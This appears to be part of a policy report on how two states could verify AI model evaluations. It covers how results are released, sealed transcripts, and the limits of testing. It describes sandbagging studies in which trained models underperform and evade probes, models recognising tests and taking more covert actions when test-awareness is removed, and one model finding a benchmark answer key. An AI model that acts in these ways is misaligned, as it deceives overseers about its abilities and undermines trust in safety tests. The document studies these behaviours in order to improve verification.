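| Pass or fail | Whether the model crossed the agreed line | The same | B cannot see why the model failed, and A cannot check a charge against it |
| Scores for each subject | How strong the model is in each field | Which fields B tests, and where the model is weak | The scores amount to an estimate of A's capabilities |
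| Full transcripts | How the model reached each answer, and whether it refused or found a loophole | B's questions, if A receives the transcripts too | They may contain usable attacks or other hazards |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) favours the least revealing kind of release. It proposes a security device for AI chips that could guarantee to each side that the other receives only the final result. The same device could prove that A ran certain automated tests at regular intervals during training. That would help B notice a dangerous ability early, but it would also show B how quickly A is advancing.

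A pass-or-fail result reveals more if B can repeat the test with a different threshold. B could first ask whether the model scores at least 50%, then 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and continue halving the range. Seven answers are enough to determine a score in whole per cent. The agreement should therefore fix the threshold and the number of tests.

Full transcripts are the best evidence in a dispute, but they are also the most dangerous to release. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts can name specific pathogens or expose weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They suggest redacting nonessential details and sharing high-risk reports only with evaluators who have strong security.

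A and B could instead seal the transcripts. The enclave would encrypt them with a new key and give each side half of the key, so that neither could read them alone. If B accused A of a violation, both would bring their halves to a guarded room and decrypt only the disputed part. Either side could refuse, so the agreement would have to define what a refusal means. B would also have to retire any question that A saw in the room.

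Another option is to let an AI system judge the transcripts and release only its verdict. Scher and Thiergart think that, with favourable developments in AI, a judge that both sides trust could verify complex properties without leaking secrets. The judge would also have to withstand attempts by the tested model to mislead it.

Outsiders may also want to see the result. *Attestable Audits* proposes publishing signed test results in a public registry, where users can check them. That suits a consumer product, but if A and B did the same, they would be informing every other state about A's model. Governments may want to keep even their procedures secret. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised the White House after Axios reported in August that the updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models would stay unpublished.

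### Getting the model to show what it can do

A secure test of the right model can still produce a score that is too low, often because testers had too little time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong.

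A model trying to break into a network needs software that gives it tools, tracks its steps and lets it recover from mistakes, and that software can change the score considerably. A's engineers may have spent months improving theirs, while B has to write its own for a model it has never used. B's score is then only a lower limit on what A can get out of the model. A also has a reason to keep the test short and its own software secret.

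The model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests. The UK AI Security Institute studied this in 2025 with a game between two of its own teams, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. A red team prepared five models, training some to sandbag and leaving others as harmless decoys. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The institute tried ten detection methods.

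Black-box methods mostly failed. The red team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones very closely, so the transcripts contained no obvious hints of sandbagging. Asking models to admit to sandbagging did not work reliably either. Probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal signals, did better at first. The red team then gave its models odd but harmless habits that set off false alarms, and the blue team lost confidence in the probes.

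According to the researchers' summary of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* on the forum LessWrong, the blue team correctly classified only one of the five models using black-box methods and deception probes, and two when it was allowed to fine-tune the models.

Fine-tuning was much better at undoing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single example from the test itself restored full performance in every case. But harmless models also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Training on related tests exposed some sandbagging models but missed those that underperformed only selectively.

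The AI Security Institute cautions that real sandbagging by a model might look different from the kind it built for the game. A deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to catch. But the game is fairly realistic for A and B, because a developer state could train its model to underperform, as the red team did.

B should therefore insist on fine-tuning the model as part of the test. It could train a temporary copy inside the enclave on its own secret examples and have the machine erase the copy afterwards. If the agreement forbids an ability, B needs to know only whether the model has it, not whether A tried to hide it. A might object that B had taught the model something new, but this objection is less plausible after one example than after thousands. Fine-tuning is harder to use for a break-in than for a quiz, because B may not be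 able to show the model a perfect solution.

There is little sign so far that models sandbag on their own in government tests. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, the institute's researchers searched data from past tests of many models for overt signs of sandbagging and found none. Some models had recognised that they were being tested, though, and some had avoided a task without openly refusing. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the game showed that a sandbagging model can leave few overt signs.

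### Models that recognise a test

A model can adapt to a test only if it can tell the test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed natural or planned. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

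The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

Part of the difference came from which model wrote the text, not from testing. The model that wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, and all the judges found text from Claude models more typical of real use. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They asked models directly, so their benchmark shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it.

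Other work checks whether models recognize tests without being asked. Anthropic has a method that translates a model's internal signals into words. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations. Models often leave such suspicions out of their written reasoning. In another Anthropic study, Claude Mythos Preview stated its suspicion in 0.8% of cases, while its internal signals suggested an unstated suspicion in 6.5%.

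Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) contains the second study and also reports an experiment on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages about being in a test, the share of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages in a separate comparison lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo has an interest in wider access for testers, but the experiment supports its argument because nobody could have run it with access only to the model's answers.

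Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between a model's behaviour in a test, *P*ₜ, and in real use, *P*ᵤ, the evaluation differential:

*ED* = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

Suppose A and B allow covert actions in at most 20% of cases. If the unedited o3 represents the model in a test and the edited o3 represents the model in use, the differential is 13.2 − 24.2 = −11 percentage points. The model would pass the test at 13.2% and then exceed the limit in use at 24.2%. Removing some sentences only roughly imitates real use, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Repeating the test would not reveal the gap, because every run takes place under test conditions.

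A model can also score higher because it recognizes the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. B would need the transcript to notice this, because the score alone would look like the result of excellent research.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic or by suppressing a model's internal signals that it is being tested, as Anthropic has done with its own models. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress these signals too. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) goes further, arguing that testing only the finished model will not be enough to judge whether it schemes. Assessors would also examine earlier versions of the model, its training tasks and its reward signals. A would probably refuse, since those records show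 how it builds its models. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to humans and strengthening safeguards after release, so that less depends on the test.

### What success and failure can show

Testing is still useful. If the model breaks into the network during a test, it has that capability, however little time B had and whether or not the model recognised the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues class such findings as stable, meaning that they hold under the conditions of the test even if the model behaves differently elsewhere. Claims that a model stays below some limit are much more fragile, especially for behaviour that it may suppress when observed.

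B still has to confirm that a success is real. The model may have changed its own score or found an answer key, and the simulated network may have been easier than a real one. A will also want proof that B did not invent the success, which the sealed transcripts could provide.

A failure is weaker evidence, even from an honest model. The formula for sampling chips, solved for *p*, gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* independent failures at 95% confidence:

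*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten failures, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 300, that limit falls to 1%, but an attacker who attempts the break-in 300 times at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also assumes that the model was trying and that B's software was as good as A's. If A trained the model to fail, even 300 failures put no limit on its true success rate.

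A and B can allow for some of this by setting the limit below the ability that worries them. Apollo notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires safety margins for uncertain assessments. If they are worried about a model completing a 32-step attack, the agreement could require further checks once a model completes 20 steps. This margin would help if B's methods were somewhat weak, but not if the model deliberately stopped at step five.
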